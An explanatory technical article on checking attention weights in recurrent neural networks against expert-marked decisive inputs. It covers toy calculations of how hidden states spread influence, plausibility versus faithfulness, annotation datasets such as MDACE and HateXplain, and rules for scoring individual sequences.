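# Checking attention weights in recurrent models against inputs known to be decisive

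## What attention weights measure in a recurrent model

A recurrent model is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier steps. The sequence might be the words of a film review, a patient's hospital visits or the samples of a pulse signal. Many recurrent models also contain an attention layer, which gives each position in the sequence a non-negative number, its attention weight, and these weights sum to 1. Colouring each position by its weight produces a heatmap, which people often read as showing what decided the output. They trust this reading more when the highest weights fall where a doctor or a linguist would have looked. Whether that trust is justified depends on what the weights measure.

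### From the inputs to a prediction

Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the inputs, each one a vector. At step $t$ the model combines the new input with the vector it carried over from the step before:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, and $f$ is the same function at every step. In the plainest recurrent models old information fades quickly. The LSTM (long short-term memory) slows the fading with a second vector, the cell state $C_t$, and with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes afresh at each step. Das, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, give the standard update, here with $g_t$ for the forget gate:

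$$C_t = g_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)$$

The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result passes to the hidden state. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly with fewer parameters. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM left to right and another right to left, then joins their hidden states at each position.

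A simple recurrent classifier predicts from the last hidden state alone. An attention layer lets it predict from all of them, in four steps:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)$$

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}$$

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t$$

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$$

The first line gives each hidden state a score using additive scoring, with $v$, $W$ and $b$ learned along with the rest of the network. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The third uses those weights to average the hidden states into one context vector $c$, and the last turns $c$ into a prediction, where $\sigma$ is whatever function produces probabilities. If the task includes a question, as in reading comprehension, the score also depends on a vector for the question. The input $x_t$ appears in none of the four lines and affects the prediction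 only through the hidden states.

The attention layer comes from machine translation. Earlier recurrent translators encoded the whole source sentence in a single fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one hidden state per source word and computed a new set of weights over these states for each word of the translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

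When the weights were plotted as a grid, with English along one side and French along the other, they looked like the word alignments a bilingual reader would draw, even though the model had been given no alignments in training. For "European Economic Area", the model put the weight for "zone" on "Area", skipping the two adjectives, and then moved back through them for the next French words. Bahdanau and colleagues offered the grid as an intuitive way to inspect the model. Later users of attention have mostly argued in the same way, that the weights must show what the model is doing because they fall in sensible places.

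The habit spread to classification. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, put one attention layer over words and another over sentences, and described the result as attending differently to more and less important content. Reading the weights this way is appealing because they require no extra computation, there is exactly one per position, and they look like percentages. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight a direct indication of how important its feature vector is relative to the others. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) presents as a hypothesis, held by some researchers, the idea that the size of a weight tracks the relevance of the data to the output. Feature vectors and data are different things, and in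 a recurrent model most of the difficulty in interpreting the weights comes from that difference.

### A weight belongs to a hidden state

Bahdanau and colleagues said from the start that each of their hidden states held information about the whole input, with a strong focus on nearby words. The strength of this focus varies between models, and a heatmap of attention weights does not show it.

A toy model shows how much can hang on this. Let the inputs and hidden states be single numbers, with

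$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

over five steps, starting from $h_0 = 0$. Suppose the decisive input, the one that determines the correct output, sits at step 2, and the attention weights come out as 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.90. On the heatmap step 2 is almost blank. But $x_2$ does not stay at step 2. It enters $h_2$ in full, $h_3$ at 0.8 of its size, $h_4$ at 0.64 and $h_5$ at 0.512. With the weights held fixed, a change of one unit in $x_2$ therefore moves the context vector by

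$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.04 \times 0.64 + 0.90 \times 0.512 = 0.02 + 0.016 + 0.0256 + 0.4608 \approx 0.52$$

Nearly all of that effect travels through the hidden state at step 5. The same sum for every input, once with these weights and once with even weights of 0.2, gives:

| Step | Attention weight | Change in $c$ per unit of input | Change in $c$ per unit if every weight were 0.2 |
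|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Step 5 has 45 times the weight of step 2 but less than twice the influence. In the last column, the weights are equal, but the first input has more than three times the influence of the last because more hidden states carry information from it.

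The error can also make the heatmap look more accurate than it is. With the same weights, suppose an expert had marked step 5 as decisive, but $x_2 = 1$ and every other input is zero. The context vector is 0.52, all of it from $x_2$, so erasing $x_2$ would reduce it to zero. Yet 0.90 of the attention falls on step 5, where the input contributed nothing.

For any recurrent model, the influence of input $i$ with the weights held fixed is

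$$\left.\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{a} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i}$$

In a model that reads in one direction, only the terms with $t \ge i$ can be nonzero, while in a BiLSTM an input can affect hidden states at both earlier and later positions. The toy calculation also holds the weights fixed. In a real model, changing $x_i$ changes the scores and therefore the weights, which adds another term.

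The factor of 0.8 acts as an LSTM's forget gate. If it were zero, each hidden state would hold only its own input, and the influence of $x_2$ would drop to 0.02, exactly its attention weight. The same five weights are thus compatible with an influence of 0.02 or 0.52, depending on a gate that the heatmap doesn't show. Weights over recurrent states can match the influence of the inputs, but whether they do depends on the trained model and has to be measured.

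Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how widely the influence on each hidden state is spread across the input words of text classifiers, in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. For each hidden state, they took the gradient of its magnitude with respect to every input word, scaled the results to sum to 1, and computed how evenly they were spread, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same influence). BiLSTMs with ordinary softmax attention averaged 0.71 on IMDb film reviews, 0.75 on newsgroup posts and 0.93 on SST, a set of single sentences with sentiment labels. IMDb reviews average 179 words in this version of the data, and at that length a score of 0.71 is equivalent to an even spread over about 40 words. For a 19-word SST sentence, 0.93 is equivalent to an even spread over about 15. The measure is rough, since it tracks only the size of the hidden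 state and does not show whether the word at a given position has the most influence on the hidden state there. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with reading a weight on $h_t$ as a weight on word $t$.

A different route to the same point comes from Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, who note that a weight pertains to the word in context and not to the word alone. They used the fact that the weights sum to 1 to rewrite the score that a linear classifier computes from the context vector:

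$$W_d\, c + b_d = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \,(W_d h_t + b_d)$$

Each bracket is the score the classifier would give if all the attention sat on position $t$, so the prediction is an average of per-position scores. If attention picked out the decisive words, only those words should give confident predictions on their own. In one SST sentence plotted for an ordinary BiLSTM, most words, including neutral ones, had nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Information had spread between positions until almost every state encoded the answer. The extent varied a lot between datasets. With additive attention, the average per-word probability was 0.89 for news articles and 0.71 for SST, but only 0.57, close to the undecided 0.5, for long hospital discharge summaries where the task was to tell chronic from acute anaemia.

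Attention weights have less effect on the context vector when the hidden states are similar. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measures this similarity as conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all, which is 1 when every state points the same way. For LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, far above the values for vectors with random directions. If the states were identical, every set of weights would give the same context vector, and the heatmap would carry no information about the prediction.

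In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that BiLSTM attention correlates only weakly with other measures of importance. They suspected this was because the model scores hidden states that any word may have influenced, while people display the scores over the original words. Some researchers have since built models that keep each hidden state closer to its own input.

### Recurrent attention in 2026

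After 2017 the Transformer, which uses attention without recurrence, became the more popular choice for sequences (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Recurrent models with attention are still used, mostly for sensor streams and clinical time series. *FIRST-ICU* applies attention to six hourly LSTM states to predict which interventions an intensive-care patient will need. *Multi-Scale Landslide Displacement Prediction and Multi-Level Early Warning* applies a BiLSTM with attention to slopes above the Three Gorges reservoir, and *Radar-Only Long-Term Beam Prediction in mmWave Vehicular Networks* (2026) uses a GRU with attention to choose radio beams for vehicles. In basic research, *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) applies attention to the updates to a recurrent memory before the model adds them up.

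The old reading of the weights also persists. *Multi-Step Forecasting of Grape Berry Temperature based on LSTM Model* (2026) correctly says that each weight reflects the importance of the corresponding hidden state, but its next sentence says that the model focuses on "the important time steps". *Predicting depth of anaesthesia from single-channel EEG using a deep TCN-BiLSTM-attention model* reports weights that spread widely over each five seconds of EEG, and infers that the model relies on broadly distributed information. That may well be true, since depth of anaesthesia changes slowly, but the even-weights column above shows why it doesn't follow from the weights.

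Das and colleagues, in their August 2026 survey, go furthest. They describe ATTAIN, a model for irregularly timed medical records that replaces the previous cell state with a weighted sum of all earlier ones:

$$C^*_{t-1} = \sum_i W_i C_i, \qquad W_i = \alpha_i\, \delta(t - t_i)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is an attention weight and $\delta$ shrinks with the time since event $i$. The model computes each $C_i$ from a weighted sum of the earlier cell states, so a large weight on Tuesday's blood test, for example, is a weight on all the information accumulated by Tuesday. If anything, this design mixes information from different events more than a plain LSTM with attention on top does. The weights therefore don't show exactly which past events drove each prediction, although the survey says they do and calls them "natively interpretable".

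*Explainable Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Recording-Level Classification of Respiratory Audio Signals* uses the same additive attention equations over a BiLSTM, but it does not treat the weights as clinical explanations without further validation.

### Three claims in one heatmap

Someone who presents a heatmap that agrees with expert opinion is usually making three claims: that the experts are right about which inputs determine the correct output, that the model uses those inputs, and that the attention weights show this use. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

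*Interpretable non-invasive glucose monitoring* (Rizal and Kim, 2026) combines all three. Its model estimates blood glucose from a pulse signal measured at the skin, using convolutional layers, then a GRU, then attention. The model's average error was 11.59 mg/dL, against 14.20 for a GRU without attention. Rizal and Kim plotted the weights for one representative test sample and found high values on the falling edge of the pulse and on the dicrotic notch, a small dip after the main peak. High glucose stiffens arteries, and stiffer arteries change the shape of the pulse in those places. They concluded from this that the model detects physiological correlates of glucose rather than noise.

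The physiology gives some support to the claim about the world, though that support comes from earlier literature on arteries, not from a test on these 23 subjects. There is no direct evidence that the model uses the notch. Nobody flattened the notch to see whether the estimate changed. The model also receives age, sex, height, weight and heart rate through a separate branch, and attention over the pulse can't show how much the estimate depends on those. The lower error doesn't show that the model uses the notch either, because a model can gain accuracy from any part of its input.

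Each segment of signal contains many heartbeats, so by the time the GRU reaches a notch in the middle, it has processed several complete pulses. Its hidden state there may hold the height of an earlier peak, the interval between beats, or slow drift in the signal. Rizal and Kim interpret the weight on $h_t$ as the importance of the signal at time $t$, but the toy model shows that this inference can fail. Their conclusion could still be correct, but the heatmap isn't much evidence for it.

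In the toy model with its decisive input at step 2, the expert is right and the model does use step 2; only the attention weights are misleading. Someone who checked the heatmap against the expert's mark would wrongly reject a good model. A mismatch, like a match, therefore needs a follow-up test of the model itself.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct, and whether or not the explanation is faithful. A heatmap that highlights the words people consider relevant is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model relied on those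 words to make its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, worse than an obviously poor one, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. They also warn that an explanation which helps people perform better is not thereby shown to be faithful. Their example is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its prediction.

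Two of their guidelines apply to checking attention against experts. First, they argue that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility, because people who could already see how the model works would not need the explanation. Second, calling a model inherently interpretable, as people used to call attention models, is only a claim until someone tests it. By the first guideline, comparing attention weights with positions that experts marked measures plausibility. The comparison can be careful and useful, but making it more precise does not make it a measure of faithfulness.

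Even careful writers confuse faithfulness with plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful attention distribution as one that puts most of its mass on decision-relevant words, but they let a human reader decide which words are relevant, so their definition describes what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warn that "attention weights are not feature importance scores" and that clinical papers commonly confuse them. In the next paragraph, they credit attention with genuine interpretability because one model's weights matched known effects of anaesthetics on brain rhythms.

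Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no annotated answer to compare against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful, because every explanation is an approximation and will fail on some inputs. For attention in a recurrent model, the degree of faithfulness will depend largely on how much the hidden states have mixed information from different tokens.

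## Deciding which inputs count as decisive

Checking attention weights against decisive inputs requires a list of those inputs, called the reference set, for every sequence. The simplest score is attention mass, the sum of the attention weights on the listed positions. Dividing the mass by the fraction of the sequence's positions that are listed gives the lift, which is 1 for uniform weights. Both numbers depend on the list as well as the model, and some seemingly minor choices about what to list can turn a high score into a low one for the same model.

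### Why the list has to come before the weights

People can find a reason for almost any pattern once they have seen it. Suppose a sequence has 20 positions and a sympathetic expert could defend 8 of them as relevant. The peak of a random heatmap then lands on a defensible position 40% of the time. If a researcher plots five such heatmaps and shows the best one, the chance that it peaks at a defensible position is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. Rizal and Kim explained the high weights on the pulse signal after plotting them for one sample, so they had no protection against such chance matches.

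An expert's judgement can also shift. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) compared how plausible people found answers when they saw no argument, an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both. The arguments swayed the ratings. Someone who sees a heatmap of the attention weights before marking a record is in a similar position, although a heatmap is not a written argument.

Instructions affect which words annotators mark, even when no heatmap is shown. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had crowd workers mark the important words in 100 film-review sentences under seven sets of instructions. Workers marked 21% of the words when asked for those whose removal would lower their confidence in the label, and 45% when the examples they saw highlighted whole phrases. Chiang and Lee then scored several explanation methods for BERT, a non-recurrent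 model, against each set of marks, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients between a blank input and the real one, scored higher than plain gradients on the removal marks (0.47 against 0.42) but lower on the phrase marks (0.34 against 0.41). Someone who chose the instructions after seeing these scores could therefore have chosen which method ranked higher.

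So the plan should include the instructions, along with the rules below for repeated evidence, missing signs, units and merging. Annotators should see each sequence and its correct label, but not the weights or the model's prediction. The researcher should freeze the marks before computing any weights on those sequences. If someone later finds a mistake, the researcher should correct it throughout the dataset, not only where the model scored badly, and report the scores from before and after the correction. The researcher also has to specify in the plan which predictions to include. For example, *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) scores explanations only where the model predicted the correct label.

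### Where the marks come from

Crowd workers are the cheapest source of annotations. Chiang and Lee paid 8 cents per text. But workers with approval rates above 80% marked nothing in about 17% of their annotations for a set of common-sense questions, even though the instructions said this would lead to rejection. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, ran a pilot with 621 workers and kept 253 of them to label about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal and to highlight their reasons.

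Treating a highlighted reason as decisive also assumes that the label is right. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers who reviewed the disagreements judged 335 of them problematic. Some of the rationales may therefore support a wrong label, although these figures don't give an error rate for the dataset because the researchers didn't review the posts where model and label agreed.

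Curated scientific annotation costs more. For *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) hired four medical professionals to mark all the evidence in 125 reports of randomised trials. Each report took 31 minutes and cost 13 dollars, while a film review took fluent English speakers 5 minutes. Only one professional marked each report, which DeYoung and colleagues considered enough given the professionals' expertise, so the level of agreement between them is unknown. Biological databases hold similar annotations, such as the sorting signals that direct proteins to their place in a cell, but they omit anything not yet studied.

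People in some professions look for evidence as part of their job. A medical coder reads a patient's chart and assigns standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which determine the bill. Each code needs support in the text. This evidence has a practical use, unlike highlights on a film review, but it follows billing rules and so leaves out anything the bill does not need.

### MDACE

Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) used this kind of work to build *MDACE*, a reference set for hospital records. They started from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care patient records that includes billing codes but does not identify the passages that support them. Two teams of two professional coders worked through charts in their usual way, coding each one from scratch and highlighting the text behind each code. They could consult the original codes and look again for any they had not accounted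 for. The project took two months.

One team coded hospital stays (Inpatient) and marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify the code. The other coded the fees of individual professionals (Profee) and tried to mark all the evidence.

| | Inpatient | Profee |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Sufficient evidence | Complete evidence |
| Charts | 302 | 52 |
| Evidence spans | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Average chart length, in tokens | 19,372 | 11,116 |
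| Spans per assigned code | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Approximate share of the chart marked | 0.15% | 1.9% |

The last two rows follow from the published averages. The instruction probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because the teams also used different codes and rules. Tokens are words or similar units, and a typical span has two.

The marks contain errors. Cheng and colleagues found cases where a coder had highlighted only "effusions" in "bilateral pleural effusions", and the annotation tool could not join separate pieces of text into one span. The codes are also uncertain. The Inpatient coders confirmed only 45% of the codes originally assigned to their charts, partly because many charts lacked notes from operations and possibly because coding standards had changed.

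Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, asked whether a code's official description was enough to find its evidence. They reduced the words to their dictionary forms, dropped the common ones, and computed what share of each description appeared in the text coders had marked. The overlap was close to zero for most codes but high for some, such as snoring. A reference set built by searching for descriptions would therefore miss the evidence for most codes.

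The wording of the evidence varies more for some codes than for others. Coders marked evidence for high blood pressure 133 times in only 8 wordings, but the 20 marks for a history of nicotine dependence had 19 wordings. One was just "in the distant past", from a sentence about smoking, so a model that put all its attention on the word "smoked" in that sentence would get no credit.

Beckh and colleagues also expected the sufficient evidence to be a subset of the complete evidence, but this held in only 55 of the 331 cases where both teams had assigned the same code to the same note. They counted only strict subsets, which excludes cases where both teams marked exactly the same text, so the count may understate how close the two sets are. Still, the "complete" evidence evidently leaves out some text that another coder would accept.

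Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, know of no other public medical coding dataset with evidence marked by experts.

### How far annotators agree

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same marks were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Mihaila lists values of 0.84 for SST-2 (film-review sentences labelled positive or negative), 0.64 for CoLA (sentences labelled for grammaticality) and 0.46 for HateXplain. These three numbers measure different things, so they don't rank the tasks by how clear the evidence is.

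For SST-2 and CoLA, two people checked rationales that a language model had written, 195 for one dataset and 51 for the other. Agreement is easier when both people start from the same suggestion. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) had four people mark SST-2 sentences without suggestions and got an alpha of 0.39. That figure is very rough because it comes from only three shared sentences, but their other datasets, with equally small samples, mostly gave similar values (the range was 0.29 to 0.66).

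The HateXplain figure of 0.46 seems to be about labels, since Mathew and colleagues report it alongside the class labels and compare it with datasets that have no rationales. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales.

In MDACE, two coders per team independently marked the same three charts. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.53 for Inpatient and 0.24 for Profee, where one coder lacked experience. It rose to 0.97 and 0.96 after the coders reviewed each other's work, so professionals can settle their differences by discussion. The alphas from before this review are a better guide to how well one coder's marks predict another's, although part of the gap came from coders marking the same finding in different places. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in Hindi, Telugu and English, also reports higher agreement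 after extra guidance and a second round of marking.

Low agreement limits the score any model can reach. Suppose annotator A marks words 1 to 4 of a 20-word sentence and annotator B marks words 3 to 6. They disagree on 4 of the 20 words, so $D_o = 0.2$. Two of their 40 decisions drawn at random would differ with probability 0.328, which makes alpha 0.39, the same as in the small SST-2 sample. A model that matches B, with a weight of 0.25 on each of words 3 to 6, has an attention mass of 1 against B but only 0.5 against A.

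If the researcher uses the weights to select a set of words and scores it by F1, which balances missed words against wrongly selected ones, no selection can average more than 0.8 over the two annotators. Attention mass allows a higher score, because a model could put all its weight on the two shared words and score 1 against both annotators. If A and B had no word in common, the average mass could not exceed 0.5.

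A model's score is therefore easier to interpret next to a human score, obtained by comparing each annotator's marks with a reference built only from the other annotators' marks. DeYoung and colleagues report an F1 of 0.80 for film reviews, but they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator, which raises the score.

### One mention out of three

Suppose that a model assigns the code for atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm, to this invented record, and that it uses the three lines that name the condition. To keep the numbers simple, each line is one position.

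| Line | Text | Attention weight | One mention marked | All mentions marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason for visit: palpitations | 0.04 | | |
| 2 | Admission note: atrial fibrillation | 0.10 | yes | yes |
| 3 | Chest X-ray clear | 0.02 | | |
| 4 | Cardiology review: AF, rate controlled | 0.34 | | yes |
| 5 | Knee pain, paracetamol given | 0.02 | | |
| 6 | Apixaban started | 0.03 | | |
| 7 | Discharge diagnosis: atrial fibrillation | 0.44 | | yes |
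| 8 | Follow-up in six weeks | 0.01 | | |

A coder who stops at the first good mention marks only line 2. That line is one eighth of the record and receives 0.10 of the attention mass, a lift of 0.8, so the weights look worse than uniform ones. If the coder marks all three mentions, the same model's weights place 0.88 of the mass on three eighths of the record, a lift of about 2.3.

The results from MDACE fit this pattern, though they come from non-recurrent models. Cheng and colleagues trained a convolutional network to put its attention on the marked evidence. On Inpatient charts, 37% of the words it highlighted were in the marked positions, rising to 69% when they also counted words that matched a marked word elsewhere in the chart. On Profee charts, where coders had tried to mark every mention, the same change raised the figure only from 33% to 41%. Beckh and colleagues, working with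 Transformers, examined explanations that shared no positions with the marked evidence and judged that about half of them meant the same thing. They made that judgement after seeing the models' evidence, so it is better for identifying problems with the reference set than for correcting the models' scores.

Exhaustive marking solves most of this, but it takes longer and changes the scale of the lift scores. In ERASER's validation data, the original rationales covered 7.45% of the text in film reviews, and exhaustive ones covered 19.10%. For trial reports, the shares were 1.38% and 4.47%. A model with all its attention on the marked words of a film review would have a lift of about 13 with the original rationales and about 5 with the exhaustive ones, so lifts from the two kinds of reference set are not comparable.

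It takes less work to mark one mention, list the acceptable equivalents in advance, and give credit for any of them. Matching by spelling alone is risky. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "hr", which can mean hour or heart rate, and "atrial fibrillation" would also match "no atrial fibrillation".

### Missing signs, units and merged marks

Some labels mean that something is absent, so no word can be marked as decisive. A post is labelled normal, for example, because it contains no abuse. Mathew and colleagues give every word of a normal post, a class that makes up 39% of the dataset, the same reference weight. Attention that concentrates on a few words then counts as a departure from the reference. *X-MuTeST* instead marks every word of a non-hateful post as 0, so the attention mass on decisive words is zero whatever the model does. Other researchers exclude such examples. DeYoung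 and colleagues removed the claims labelled "not enough info" from a fact-checking dataset, and Mihaila kept only the ungrammatical sentences of CoLA.

Leaving such cases out of the average seems right, as long as the results include how many there were. Cases where text can support only part of a code are harder to spot. For example, one MDACE code means "thoracic aneurysm without mention of rupture", and the coder marked only "thoracic aortic aneurysm" because no text could support the second half.

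The unit of annotation can't be finer than the positions that receive attention weights. If a model has one weight per hospital visit, the reference set has to consist of visits, even when a single blood test was decisive. If it has one weight per word, the set can consist of single words, phrases or sentences. Larger units have one advantage for recurrent models. Hidden states mix neighbouring words, so a high weight just after the marked phrase may still reflect it. But larger units also cover more of the sequence, so random weights hit them more often. Beckh and colleagues kept exact matches separate from near ones, where the extra words had to fall within a window of 10 tokens, so readers can see how much the tolerance contributes.

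When several annotators mark a sentence, their marks also have to be combined into one reference set. In the 20-word sentence above, the annotators marked six words in total, two of which both marked. The model that copies annotator B has an attention mass of 1 and a lift of 3.3 on all six words, but a mass of 0.5 and a lift of 5 on the two shared words. Since mass is higher on the full set and lift is higher on the shared words, there is good reason to choose the reference set before seeing either score.

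With three or more annotators, a majority vote drops reasons that only one person gave, while a union keeps them along with any careless marks. Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models on each kind of label. For one method on Portuguese comments, F1 for matching human rationales was 0.75 with majority labels and 0.56 with union labels, although the models' training labels differed as well as the reference. Mathew and colleagues average the marks and sharpen the result with a parameter tuned on validation data. This tuning is reasonable for a training target, but in a check it would let a model's performance influence the reference.

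### When the expert's reason is not the pattern in the data

Even a perfect account of expert reasoning may not describe what predicts the label. In the invented record, line 6 mentions apixaban, a blood thinner often given for atrial fibrillation. The drug has other uses, so a coder wouldn't assign the code because of it. But the drug and the code will often occur together in a large collection of records, and a model can learn to rely on that. Beckh and colleagues found this kind of evidence in their models' explanations, such as "acyclovir" next to "shingles". If the drug did drive the prediction, attention on it would be faithful but would still count as an error against the reference set.

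*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) used several kinds of model, including an LSTM, to test whether a human rationale alone gives the same prediction as the full text and whether it includes all the relevant information. It concluded that matching human rationales may not lead to good results on either measure. The decisive input is known from the construction of the data only when an experimenter inserts the signal that determines the label.

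Models trained for medical coding may learn indirect cues because the evidence for a code may be missing from their input. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for supporting text in the discharge summaries of MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of hospital records, and found none for 20.6% of the code assignments. The original coders had worked from the whole chart, but the public release used in the study contains only the summaries. The language model may also have overlooked some evidence that was there. Where the evidence is missing, a model that predicts the code correctly must be using something that no coder would mark.

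## Checking individual sequences

Once the reference set is fixed, a researcher can start by comparing the attention weights in a single sequence with the inputs marked as decisive. This helps catch mechanical errors, such as weights lined up with the wrong words, that an average over thousands of sequences would hide. Estimating a success rate requires more than one sequence.

### Choosing a case and confirming the prediction

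The researcher should write down how to choose cases before plotting any weights. The simplest rule is to draw them at random from the test set. A narrower rule also works if readers can see how many cases each condition removed. In *Paying Attention to Attention*, Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018) trained a hierarchical attention network with LSTM layers to predict when a customer's chat with an airline's automated assistant should go to a human agent. They wanted to study chats in which the weights were nearly equal across the customer's messages. Of the 1,268 chats that needed a human, 138 met their threshold for nearly equal weights, and the network had classified 85 of those correctly. Readers can work out from these counts that the 85 chats are about 7% of those that needed a human.

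The researcher should next run the model on the chosen sequence and check whether it predicts the right label. Cases with wrong predictions belong in a separate group. If the weights fall on the marked input and the prediction is still wrong, attention on that input is evidently not enough for a correct prediction. The researcher should also note the predicted probability and whether the sequence was in the training data, since a model can memorise training examples.

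### From weights to words and residues

The weights are easy to extract from a model with one attention layer. In a hierarchical network like the one Freeman and colleagues used, a word's weight in the whole chat is its weight within its message multiplied by the message's weight.

Matching the weights to the original input causes more trouble, because many models take inputs of a fixed length. *MULocDeep* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a recurrent model of the same name that predicts where in a cell a protein ends up. Its input always has 1,000 positions, one per amino acid (residue). For longer proteins, the software joins the first 500 residues to the last 500. In a protein of 1,400 residues, position 501 of the input is therefore residue 901. Residues 501 to 900 have no weights, so the case can't be scored if the decisive input lies among them.

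The software adds blank positions, known as padding, to the end of shorter proteins. These must not count towards $T$, the length of the sequence. In a protein of 200 residues, uniform attention would give each residue 1/200, or 0.005, so a weight of 0.003 is below uniform. If the protein is padded to 1,000 positions and someone divides by that length instead, they would get a uniform value of 0.001 and think the weight was three times as large. Some models also give padding a share of the attention, in which case the researcher should rescale the weights on the real positions so that they sum to 1.

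Other models split words into pieces. If "apixaban" becomes three pieces, the word's weight is the sum of their three weights, and the researcher compares it with a uniform value of $3/T$. If a position covers a window of a signal, the researcher has to widen any smaller mark to fit the window.

After these corrections, multiplying each weight by $T$ shows how it compares with the uniform value. A weight of 0.10 is twice the uniform value in a sentence of 20 words and 50 times the uniform value in a document of 500. It also helps to check whether the profile has any peaks at all. Freeman and colleagues used perplexity:

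$$\text{Perp}(a) = 2^{H(a)}, \qquad H(a) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \log_2 a_t$$

Perplexity is the number of equally weighted positions that would give the same spread. For the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it is 2.59, or 0.41 below the maximum of 3. Freeman and colleagues first tried calling a profile uniform if its perplexity was within 0.5 of the maximum, but that rule counted this example as uniform, and they thought it had a clear peak. They chose a threshold of 0.18 after looking at 100 random chats for each candidate. Their chats averaged only 3.4 customer messages. For long sequences, the ratio of perplexity to $T$ is easier to compare between cases.

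### A matched sequence, and what counts as a hit

Some models put high weights near the start or end of every sequence, regardless of its content. To detect this, the researcher should compare the weights with those for a matched sequence, one of similar length and kind that lacks the decisive input. For a hospital record, this could be another patient's record with the same layout but without the diagnosis. For a protein, it could be the same residues in random order. This comparison shows only where the weights fall. Removing an input to see how the prediction changes is a separate test.

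Suppose a protein of 200 residues has its signal in the first 10, which receive 0.30 of the attention. They are 5% of the protein, so the lift is 6. In the shuffled copy, where the signal is gone, the first 10 residues still receive 0.20, a lift of 4. Most of the attention to these residues was therefore due to their position at the start of the protein.

A scoring rule can take this into account:

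| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hit | The highest weight is on the marked span, and the lift there is at least 2 and at least twice the lift at the same positions in the matched sequence |
| Near miss | The case fails as a hit but passes the same tests once the span is extended by 5 positions on each side |
| Miss | The case fails both, which includes flat profiles |
| Not scorable | The model predicted the wrong label, or the input was cut before it reached the marked span |

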